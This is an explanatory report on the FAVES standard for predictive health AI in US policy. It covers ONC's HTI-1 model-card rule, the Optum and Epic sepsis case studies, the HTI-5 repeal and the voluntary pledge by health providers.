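# FAVES: fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe AI in US health policy

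## Where the five words came from and what they mean

FAVES is a standard for predictive software in health care, under which a good tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), published the five words and their definitions in April 2023 in a proposed rule called HTI-1.

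### ONC and the software it certifies

ONC runs a certification program for electronic health records, the software in which hospitals and doctors keep patients' charts. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for some Medicare programs, so vendors have a strong reason to apply. The software must meet a list of criteria, which ONC can change by regulation. The program does not cover health software in general. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) explains that the final rule kept this limit, but predicts that the changes will still affect a broad patient population.

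ONC's certification criteria have included decision support since 2010. Congress had defined a qualified electronic health record partly by its capacity to "provide clinical decision support", which gave ONC a legal basis for including it. The early criterion covered rules and alerts, such as a warning that two drugs interact. ONC later required certified software to show users the citation behind such advice, who developed it, who paid for it and when it was last revised.

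Decision support software usually starts with a guideline that experts agree on, which a programmer turns into if-then statements (if a woman is 45 to 54 and at average risk of breast cancer, recommend a yearly mammogram). A predictive decision support intervention, or predictive DSI, instead learns relationships from training data and produces an output, such as a risk score, to support a decision. *Two Sides of the AI/ML Coin in Health Care*, by three ONC officials, Marchesini, Smith and Everson, described guideline-based tools as working from how the world should be and predictive tools as working from how it is. Predictive tools can therefore address questions for which no guideline exists, such as whether a patient will turn up for an appointment. They can also reproduce poor practice, because what doctors commonly do is not always what works best.

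The category is wide. The same officials' slides for ONC's advisory committee, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (Marchesini, Smith and Everson, 2023), give examples ranging from simple regression formulas for heart risk to neural networks and ChatGPT. Whether a product counts depends on how it works, not on how much damage a mistake could do. According to guidance in ONC's *Decision support interventions*, ONC left developers to decide for themselves whether a product fit the definition under the final rule.

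None of this made ONC a safety regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that counts as a device because its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. ONC could not approve or forbid a model on those grounds, but it could attach conditions to certified record software, which supplies much of the data that models run on and often shows their results to doctors. Both agencies' rules apply to some products. The law firm Akin Gump's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* said the final rule appeared to add requirements for AI software that the FDA already regulated as a device.

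### A market for lemons

In the Federal Register, ONC's case for acting relied on an old economics paper, George Akerlof's on the market for "lemons", which deals with used cars. The seller knows whether a car is bad (a lemon) and the buyer does not, so the buyer offers a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average car for sale gets worse, buyers lower their offers again, and the cycle repeats.

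ONC thought predictive models were in a similar position. A developer knows how it built and tested its model, but a hospital often cannot find out. A company that spends more on a better model then cannot prove that the model is better, earns no more for it and eventually leaves the market. ONC had direct evidence that information was missing, because Lu and colleagues had compared commonly used clinical models with fifteen published reporting guidelines in 2021 and found low adherence. It cited general economics, but no case from health care, to support the claim that good developers leave, so that claim is better read as a prediction.

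Marchesini and colleagues told the advisory committee that there are two classic remedies. Somebody can certify quality, as medical licensing boards do, or the law can require sellers to disclose what they know, as with nutrition labels and vehicle history reports. ONC chose disclosure. It set no minimum score for any of the five qualities and left users to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe enough.

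ONC also worried about "model risk", which it traced to two causes, drawing on guidance that bank regulators wrote for financial models. The first is error, such as when a developer leaves out an important variable or assumes that data will be available when the model is used, but they arrive later. The second is misuse. Even an accurate model can harm patients if people use it in a setting or for a decision that its developers didn't intend. Disclosure helps prevent misuse only if someone at the hospital reads it and acts on it.

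### How the acronym arose

Jeffery Smith, deputy director of ONC's certification and testing division, explained the origin of FAVES at a health technology conference in March 2024. About three years earlier, HHS Secretary Xavier Becerra had asked ONC to look into bias in health care algorithms. Staff talked to people in the field and read the research, then asked what an agency with certification authority could do. They wanted to help users understand the quality of a model, which required defining quality. "So, we came up with an acronym," Smith said, as quoted in *HTI-1 final rule now in effect, with an eye on AI* (Miliard, 2024). By his account, the acronym came early and guided the rest of the work on HTI-1.

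Before the proposed rule came out, Marchesini and colleagues wrote in their blog post that "we've taken to calling" good predictive tools FAVES. In ONC's *Increasing the Transparency and Trustworthiness of AI in Health Care*, staff called it "our catchy acronym" and acknowledged that it left out the related ideas "reliable" and "secure".

### The five definitions

The definitions take up five sentences on page 23779 of the Federal Register, each with a footnote to a source.

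A *fair* tool shows no biased performance, prejudice or favoritism toward a person or group because of "inherent or acquired characteristics". ONC cites a 2018 paper by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues on machine learning and health equity.

An *appropriate* tool is "well matched to the specific contexts and populations" in which people use it. This definition cites a 2021 article by Richard Ribón Fletcher and colleagues on fairness, bias and appropriate use of AI in global health.

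A *valid* tool has been shown to estimate its target accurately and as expected in both internal and external data. Internal data come from the same source as the data used to build the model, while external data come from elsewhere, typically another hospital system. Testing a model on external data is called external validation. This definition comes from the 2015 TRIPOD statement, which sets out what researchers should report about a model that diagnoses disease or predicts its course.

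An *effective* tool has demonstrated "meaningful benefit in real-world conditions". ONC cites a 2014 primer by Amit Singal and colleagues on efficacy and effectiveness trials. In the primer's terms, a treatment has efficacy if it works under ideal trial conditions and is effective if it works in ordinary practice.

To be *safe*, a tool must be free of unacceptable risks, and its probable benefits must outweigh its probable risks. ONC expressly counted risks to privacy and security among the unacceptable risks. The phrase about unacceptable risks follows ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices.

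"Valid" and "effective" both require evidence. However good a model may be, it is not valid in ONC's sense unless someone has tested it on outside data, and it is not effective unless someone has measured its benefit. "Safe" partly depends on "effective", because it is hard to weigh a model's benefit against its risk without knowing the size of the benefit.

"Fair" has the least settled meaning of the five. Elsewhere in the proposed rule, ONC described bias as unequal performance across groups, or unequal predictions for similar people in different groups. A week after publication, Marchesini and colleagues added that the impact of using a fair model should be similar across groups. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

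### The algorithm that predicted cost

ONC's example of unfairness was a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for a program offering extra help with complex illnesses. It gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program, and those between the 55th and the 96th were flagged for a possible place, depending on their doctor's input, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

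In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with about 26% more chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile. Without the disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who got extra help, rather than 17.7%.

This happened because the algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, and its users treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Black patients have less access to care, so insurers and health systems spend less on them than on equally sick White patients. A Black patient with several uncontrolled conditions could therefore have the same predicted cost as a White patient with fewer, and be judged equally healthy.

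The case is awkward for any checklist because the algorithm was doing its stated job of predicting costs. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explained that Black patients' recorded costs were on par with those of healthier White patients. A developer who compared predicted with actual costs for each race would have seen little wrong. The model might even count as valid under a literal reading of ONC's definition, since it estimates its "targeted values" well enough. It fails on fairness, but someone would have to measure illness rather than costs to see that.

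When the researchers changed the algorithm to account for more than future cost, the bias fell by 84%, Government Technology reported. They also warned that the algorithm "is not unique" and represented a general approach to predicting risk in the health sector.

The article in *Science* did not name the developer, but New York's insurance and health regulators did that October. In a letter to UnitedHealth Group, they identified the product as Impact Pro and called its results "unlawful in New York". They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The case was still a common example in Washington more than four years later. At a Senate hearing in February 2024, Senator Ron Wyden (2024) named UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum as the developer and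 said nobody had been watching. It is unclear whether Optum has since changed what the product predicts.

### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognize as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model to predict it. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's medical record software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

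ONC cited the model as a failure of validity. The evidence came from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), in which Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had produced a score every 15 minutes, and the team checked the scores against a definition of sepsis that combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes and clinical signs. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%.

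The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The team found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

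Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published online by IHPI, a University of Michigan health policy institute. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognized, at the time they recognized it. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but he and Epic disagreed about what should count as sepsis and when it began.

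This somewhat complicates the lemons story. Epic had published a figure that was correct under the definition Epic used, but a hospital needed to know that definition.

A model can likewise be "valid" without being "effective". Epic's model did fairly well when measured against the company's own target, but a warning changes nothing for the patient if the doctor already suspects sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught in Michigan, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. An alert might have helped those 183, who made up 7% of all sepsis cases, but the study looked back at records and could not show whether any patient would have fared better.

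Whether the first version was safe depends on how one weighs those 183 patients against the 6,971 stays with an alert, most of which were false alarms. Clinicians who see many false alarms tend to start ignoring alerts, including true ones. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed more cases, and a lower one would have done the opposite. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The Michigan team thought the model's wide adoption raised fundamental concerns about how the country manages sepsis.

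"Appropriate" matters when the same model is used in different hospitals. A later study of nine hospitals in one network found that the first version did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at "lower-acuity hospitals", where patients are less sick, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of published AUCs for the first version, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital near the top of that range could reasonably call the model valid, though the same software would be a poor match for a cancer center.

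Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems after the new version went live. The new version outperformed the first at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no sign of unfair performance.

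On this evidence the second version is valid by ONC's definition, at least after local training, but its fit still varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37, so a threshold copied from one would not catch the same share of cases at the other. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count comes back, which at Michigan ruled out 30% of the encounters with sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not design the study to measure deaths or other outcomes and called for research that would, so their results leave open whether the model is effective by ONC's definition.

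How valid the model is depends, again, on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, hiding its scores from clinicians. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting, 0.89 under the definition they had trained the model on, and 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance. When they kept only predictions made before a clinician had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis, the AUC under the training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

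Hospitals have been slow to switch. Epic told Wong and colleagues that as of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organizations were still using the first. The old model may work tolerably at some of those hospitals, and retraining takes effort. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 past encounters to do it. Still, the Michigan results had been public for four years by then, and the lemons argument depends on buyers acting on what they learn about a bad product.

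## How HTI-1 turned FAVES into disclosure, and how HTI-5 ended it

ONC published the final HTI-1 rule on January 9, 2024. The rule required developers of certified health record software to give users information about each predictive tool they supplied, and left users to judge the tool against FAVES. ONC said it was not approving any tool or guaranteeing its quality.

### Why ONC set no thresholds

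ONC did not require particular measures or minimum scores for the five qualities because it thought this would be premature without agreement on how to measure them. Industry groups and universities were working on ways to test predictive tools, but their methods differed and few organizations applied them consistently.

The sepsis model lends this some support. Its first version performed so much better at some hospitals than at others that, under a federal minimum AUC of, say, 0.75, the same software would have passed at one and failed at another. A fairness standard is even harder to set, because when a disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect risk score can both correspond to the same risk in every group and produce equal rates of false alarms and missed cases. A regulator that required either property would have ruled out the other.

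HTI-1 set no thresholds for FAVES, so a developer could fail only the duty to disclose. A developer could comply by disclosing an AUC of 0.55, and could violate the rule with an excellent model if the model's description was out of date.

The lack of agreed measures also weakened disclosure. Nutrition labels help shoppers compare two cereals partly because the law fixes the units. HTI-1 fixed the headings but let each developer choose its own measures. One company could report how well its model predicted sepsis under its own definition, and a competitor could use a different one. ONC could have required every developer to report a named measure without setting a minimum score, but that would also have needed some of the agreement it thought was missing.

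### The 31 source attributes

HTI-1 called the required facts "source attributes". Predictive tools had 31 of them, which had to be described in plain language. People in the industry usually called the full set an AI model card, a term from the 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting* by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues.

Some attributes only identify the tool, such as who developed it, who funded the work and what its output means. Most of the remaining attributes fit one of the five FAVES terms better than the other four, although the regulation does not group them that way.

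| Word | Attributes that bear on it | Could the developer answer "not available"? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Steps taken to reduce bias; how well the data represent different groups; fairness measured in internal and external data | For external data and the hospital's own data |
| Appropriate | Intended use, patients and users; uses to avoid; relevance of the training data to the intended setting | No |
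| Valid | Accuracy in internal and external data; who ran the external tests; how often the developer rechecks accuracy | For external data and the hospital's own data |
| Effective | References to studies of outcomes, such as deaths or length of stay | Yes |
| Safe | Known risks and limitations; how often the developer corrects performance after finding a problem | For the correction schedule |

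"Effective" has the fewest attributes, with one out of 31. For that attribute, developers only have to give references to studies, and a developer with none can say so. This is a serious gap, because hospitals buy prediction tools in the hope that patients will do better.

Developers could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including everything about external validation. Disclosing that nobody had tested a model on outside data still gave buyers important information, since such a model does not meet ONC's definition of "valid". But a developer could leave those entries empty indefinitely and keep its certification.

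A card could have helped with the algorithm that predicted cost. Its attributes include the tool's output, which was a patient's expected cost, and its intended use, which was to find patients who needed extra care. A careful reader might have seen the mismatch without access to the data. The problem with the sepsis model would be harder to spot, because a developer could truthfully describe its output as a score for the likelihood of sepsis and might never mention that the training data identified sepsis from billing codes.

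The fairness entries relied on nine kinds of patient data, including race, language, date of birth and social circumstances. The federal requirements on fairness were already shrinking before the repeal. After an executive order in January 2025, ONC told developers in guidance that certified software no longer had to support data on two of the nine, sexual orientation and gender identity.

### The risk management duty

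HTI-1 also regulated how developers worked. A developer had to carry out "intervention risk management" for each predictive tool it supplied. This meant analyzing the tool's risks, taking steps to reduce them, and setting policies for governing the tool, including how the developer acquired, managed and used data.

The analysis had to cover eight characteristics: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. A reliable tool performs consistently, a robust one keeps working when conditions change, and an intelligible one produces output that its users can understand. ONC's staff had admitted leaving two ideas, "reliable" and "secure", out of their acronym, and the binding text partly made up for the omission. The eight don't include "appropriate" or "effective", so a developer could complete the analysis without asking whether its tool helped anyone.

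Developers had to publish a summary of these practices, the only part of the scheme that a patient or researcher could read without access to a hospital's software. The summary described the developer's methods but did not have to report what the analysis found about a particular tool.

### Which tools the rule covered

The proposed rule of April 2023 would have applied to any predictive tool that certified software enabled or connected to, whoever had made it. In the final rule, ONC limited the duties to tools that the record developer supplied as part of its certified product.

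"Supplied" also covered another company's model if the record developer offered it to customers as part of the product and so took responsibility for it. But if a hospital bought a model elsewhere, the record developer did not have to provide information about it. According to ONC, this was true even if the model ran on data from the certified record and showed its results there. The model's maker did not have to provide any information either, unless it also sold certified software. A later ONC proposal, HTI-2, would have required software to flag missing attributes for such tools, but ONC did not finalize that part, Fox reported in *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

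The rule placed no duty on users, so hospitals did not have to read the attributes, act on them or record that they had looked. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centers, says that a hospital that builds its own model is effectively a developer and must be able to provide all 31 attributes. That may be sensible practice, but it goes further than ONC's guidance, which puts the duties on developers of certified software.

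The software had to show the attributes only to a "limited set of identified users", and each hospital could decide who they were. A hospital could therefore comply fully without giving its night nurses access to the model cards.

### Whether anyone used the information

The duties took effect on January 1, 2025. The best evidence on whether hospitals were equipped to judge predictive tools comes from a 2023 national survey of hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed the survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the developer of their record software. ONC's narrower final rule therefore still covered the most common source of models, but it missed much of what hospitals bought elsewhere or built themselves.

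Among the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, those that belonged to a larger system and those that built their own models were more likely to do so. The survey predates the model cards, so it can't show what they changed, but its results suggest that disclosure would have helped some hospitals more than others. A hospital without the staff to test a model may well lack the staff to interpret an AUC, although it also has the most to gain from someone else's test results.

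The evidence on the model cards themselves is thin on both sides. ONC concluded that clinicians under pressure made little use of them, but the press accounts of that finding give no count of how often anyone opened one. In the cards' favor, *Appendix C* makes the attributes a required item when a hospital considers a new clinical AI tool, and says that several major academic centers adopted model cards as their documentation format because of the rule, but it doesn't name them.

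### What HTI-5 removed

ONC proposed to repeal the model card requirements in December 2025 as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulatory rule. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory approach to AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

The final rule came out on October 26, 2026, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. It was milder than the proposal, cutting 14 criteria and revising seven, as reported by Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The AI provisions got no such reprieve. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists three removals:

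- the requirement to display source attributes for predictive tools
- the risk management duty
- the continuing duty to review both and keep them up to date

The criterion on decision support survives in a reduced form. Certified software apparently still has to let authorized users switch on decision support tools, including predictive ones, because Pennic's list does not include the paragraph on that function. But the software no longer has to explain the tools. The repeal does not stop vendors from continuing to publish their cards.

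The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report the Government Accountability Office sent to Congress in November. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's essay on the repeal, gives the December date for the end of the model card and risk management requirements, which will have lasted four days short of two years.

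It is less clear how strictly ONC enforced them during that time. In 2025 it announced that it would not enforce several certification requirements. A summary on Mondaq does not list the model cards among them, but it does list some "assurances", the regulatory heading that covers the duty to keep the attributes current. ONC may therefore have relaxed that duty while leaving the original disclosure requirement in force.

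ONC put the five definitions in its explanation of HTI-1, not in the binding text, so HTI-5 did not repeal them. The binding text required attributes and risk practices without using the acronym FAVES.

### The argument over the repeal

ONC's reasons were that clinicians seldom opened the cards during care, that compliance was costly and discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already dealt with the safety and fairness of algorithms. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that favored the repeal, reports that ONC also said the requirements fell on a relatively limited group of developers and that it had not seen benefits to justify the cost.

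The cost argument is hard to assess. HHS estimated that HTI-5 would save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, but both figures cover the entire rule, including the 14 deleted criteria and lighter testing, and don't separate out the cost of the model cards. Developers did spend money on the cards, because they had to build the screens, collect the information and keep it current for every tool they supplied.

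The point about a limited group of developers is fair, since an electronic health record company had to disclose its sepsis model while a rival that sold only sepsis models did not. But ONC had created much of that imbalance when it narrowed the final version of HTI-1, and it could have reduced it by finalizing the HTI-2 proposal.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some argued that ONC was looking at the wrong readers, because hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams were the ones who needed the cards. These teams might read a card once before the hospital switched the tool on and again when something went wrong. In a February letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) likened the attributes to a nutrition label. On that comparison, the attributes can help someone choose a tool even if nobody reads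 them while using it.

The commenters have the stronger argument. HTI-1 let hospitals restrict the cards to a few chosen users, so low use at the bedside is poor evidence that the cards failed. ONC was partly responsible for the confusion, because it had justified the rule in 2024 as providing information to guide decisions "at the time and place of care". The cards probably did fall short of that aim. But ONC would have needed evidence from purchasing teams to show that they ignored the cards too.

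The decision looks stranger because ONC kept all 13 privacy and security criteria, which it had also proposed to remove. Providers had objected that they would have to check for those features themselves, and small and rural hospitals worried that they lacked the bargaining power to get them into a contract. Gayed defends the different treatment by arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, whereas a vendor's explanation of its AI is a design choice that the market can handle. But a hospital can find out which patients were in the training data only if the developer tells it, while it can check fairly quickly whether its software requires a second password.

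The other federal rules fill only part of the gap. Many decision support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they use. It covers only the "fair" part of FAVES, and it binds hospitals and insurers, not developers. A hospital trying to comply would want to know whether a model uses race as an input and how it performs for different groups, which is information the model card was supposed to provide.

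The two rules also took opposite views of the market. In 2023 ONC relied on the lemons argument, but in the HTI-5 final rule it argued that lower barriers to entry would bring in more developers and give providers more choice. Both arguments could be true, but a larger choice of models whose quality buyers cannot observe is the situation Akerlof described. ONC's head, Tom Keane, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". The developers' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several of HTI-5's changes the day it was released, though its statement did not mention model cards.

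From December 28, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on that. A small rural hospital, with one record vendor and no data scientists, is in much the same position as it was over privacy, but this time ONC did not keep the requirement.

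## The White House pledge and FAVES in HHS policy

On December 14, 2023, the day after ONC finalized HTI-1, the White House announced that 28 health care providers and insurers had pledged to apply FAVES to their use of AI. President Biden's advisers Brainard, Tanden and Prabhakar wrote that government action alone would not achieve the president's aims for AI in health care.

### Who signed and who organized it

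The pledge followed similar commitments that 15 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had made to the White House. HHS dated all 15 companies' commitments to July 2023, but according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, only seven companies signed that month. The other eight signed in September. In a press release reproduced in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Biden Administration Announces Voluntary Commitments from Leading Healthcare Companies* (2023), HHS described developers as the "supply-side" of AI and the new signatories as the "demand-side".

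| Type of organization | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Insurers and companies that own them | Premera Blue Cross, Oscar, Devoted Health, CVS Health |
| Online clinic | Curai Health |
| Northeastern health systems | Mass General Brigham, Tufts Medicine, Boston Children's Hospital, Bassett, Hackensack Meridian, Geisinger, Main Line Health, WellSpan |
| Southern health systems | Duke, Emory, Houston Methodist, Medical University of South Carolina, HealthFirst (Florida) |
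| Midwestern health systems | Sanford, Rush, OSF, Fairview, Endeavor, Allina |
| Western health systems | UC Davis, UC San Diego, Keck Medicine, John Muir |

UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm that predicted cost, was not among them.

It is unclear who organized the pledge. National Law Review's *Healthcare Payors and Providers and AI Companies Commit* (2024) says the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that writes guidance on AI in health care, "led and organized" it. But the JD Supra version of the same law firm article leaves this out, and the White House announcement, the HHS release and the pledge don't name an organizer.

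Several signatories said they had done the work themselves. Sanford Health's chief executive, Bill Gassen, said he was "honored to help lead this effort" and described several weeks of collaboration (Wicklund, 2023, *Biden Administration Touts Collaboration in Forming AI Governance*). Oscar's technology chief told Fierce Healthcare that the 28 organizations "got together" to work out how to use the models. The signatories probably wrote the pledge together, with encouragement from the White House. The coalition may have helped, but the only evidence that it led the effort is one sentence in one version of an article.

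About ten more organizations joined later. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, put the total at "nearly 40" when it announced that it had signed.

### The five promises

ONC published the text of the pledge as *Health Sector AI Commitments* (2023). The signatories promised to:

1. develop AI "vigorously" to improve care and how people pay for it, with aims that include health equity, wider access, lower costs and less burnout among clinicians
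2. work with peers and partners to make outcomes consistent with FAVES
3. tell users when content comes largely from AI and no human has reviewed or edited it
4. follow a risk management framework, which includes keeping track of all applications that run on "frontier models" and dealing with the harm they might cause
5. research and develop AI quickly but responsibly

The first promise is mainly to use more AI. The third is the easiest to check, because a patient either receives a notice with an AI-written message or doesn't.

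The fourth promise borrows heavily from HTI-1. Signatories agreed to the same risk analysis, risk reduction and governance that the rule required of software developers. HTI-1 applied only to tools that a record developer supplied, but signatories promised to analyze every frontier model they used, including those they had bought elsewhere, built themselves or adapted from open-source software. Keeping that promise would have filled a large gap in the rule.

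Under the fifth promise, signatories would try out new uses on test data where practicable, monitor results after launch and expect everyone who developed or used a frontier model to have training. They also promised to share best practices with the public, but did not promise to publish their risk analyses or lists of applications. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the AI companies had gone further by agreeing to publish transparency reports on their safety procedures and their red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

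### Which uses of AI the pledge covered

The signatories defined frontier models as large-scale machine learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. ONC had used the failures of Epic's sepsis model and Optum's cost algorithm to explain FAVES, but each did only one task, so neither met the definition. The drafters may not have intended this, because elsewhere they referred to "predictive and other frontier model uses".

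The five words also fit general-purpose models less well than they fit risk scores. For example, it is harder to say what "valid" means for a chatbot drafting a reply to a patient's question than for a risk score, which has an obvious target to estimate, such as whether the patient develops sepsis.

The signatories said FAVES should apply "where feasible" to models that support clinical decisions. That excludes billing and scheduling, and arguably insurers' coverage decisions, although the risk management promise did cover administrative uses. Hospitals' use of predictive AI was growing fastest in billing. Among hospitals with any predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025).

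### From tools to outcomes

HTI-1 used the five FAVES terms to describe software, while Brainard and colleagues applied them to the health care outcomes that AI leads to. Under the signatories' definitions in the pledge, a model's *outcomes* had to be fair, effective and safe, but "appropriate" and "valid" applied to the *outputs* of "model and process". The drafters also loosened two of ONC's definitions, dropping the mention of biased performance from "fair" and the word "meaningful" from "effective".

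Judging outcomes makes sense for a hospital, because the same prediction can help or harm a patient depending on what staff do with it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes a scheduling tool at the University of California, San Francisco, that used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict who would miss an appointment, then double-booked those patients' slots. If both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. The health system decided to offer likely no-shows flexible times, video visits and help with transportation or childcare instead. The predictions could be equally accurate under either approach, but double-booking gave some patients worse care because of characteristics such as their ethnicity.

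Hospitals can also measure outcomes more easily than developers can, because they have the patients' records. Working out what caused a change in outcomes is difficult. If deaths from sepsis fall after a hospital starts using a model, better staffing might be the reason.

The pledge had no deadline, though signatories said they would revisit the commitments "at reasonable intervals". It also set no penalty and did not name anyone to check compliance. HHS added that signing did not determine whether an organization was complying with federal law. A hospital that ignored the pledge risked little more than its reputation, whereas a software developer could lose its certification for ignoring HTI-1.

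### What the signatories did afterwards

There is very little evidence that the pledge changed what the signatories did, and neither they, the White House nor HHS seems to have published a progress report. Cedars-Sinai described its AI Council, which reviews the use of AI tools, and its membership in a Microsoft-led network that shares methods for responsible AI. But it presented the pledge as consistent with its existing strategy, so signing may have required few changes.

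Two original signatories, Mass General Brigham and Emory, later took part in tests of Epic's second sepsis model. However, academic hospitals did such research before the pledge, and the sepsis model is not a frontier model.

Chang and colleagues compared national survey answers from mid-2023, before the pledge, with answers from mid-2024, after it, and found some improvement. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share that had tested most or all of their models on their own data rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The researchers did not report signatories separately, and ONC finalized HTI-1 the same week as the pledge, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of either.

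The improvement also did not reach independent hospitals, which needed it most. The share of hospitals testing most or all models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in larger systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. Almost all the original signatories that treated patients were large health systems, so the pledge was unlikely to narrow that gap.

### FAVES in HHS plans

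Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, gave HHS several tasks on AI. By Brainard and colleagues' account, these included:

- developing frameworks, policies and possible regulations for responsible use of AI
- setting up a program to record safety incidents involving AI
- giving priority to grants for innovation in underserved communities
- working to ensure that health care organizations using AI complied with nondiscrimination law

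The three advisers used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" from the order's title when describing these tasks. They used the acronym FAVES only for the pledge.

HHS published its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* in January 2025, shortly before Biden left office. The plan ran to nearly 200 pages and had four goals, one of which was to promote trustworthy development and responsible use, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS publishes AI Strategic Plan*. Its overall objective was to improve "quality, safety, efficiency, accessibility, equitability, and outcomes". Like FAVES, that list includes safety and something close to fairness, but it leaves out validity and appropriateness. Neither the objective nor the goals used the acronym.

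President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the same month. On January 23 he signed an order to remove "barriers" to AI innovation, as the law firm Epstein Becker & Green noted. The revocation did not cancel HTI-1, which ONC had proposed six months before Biden's order and issued under an act of Congress. It also did not formally end the pledge, although the administration that had promoted it had left office.

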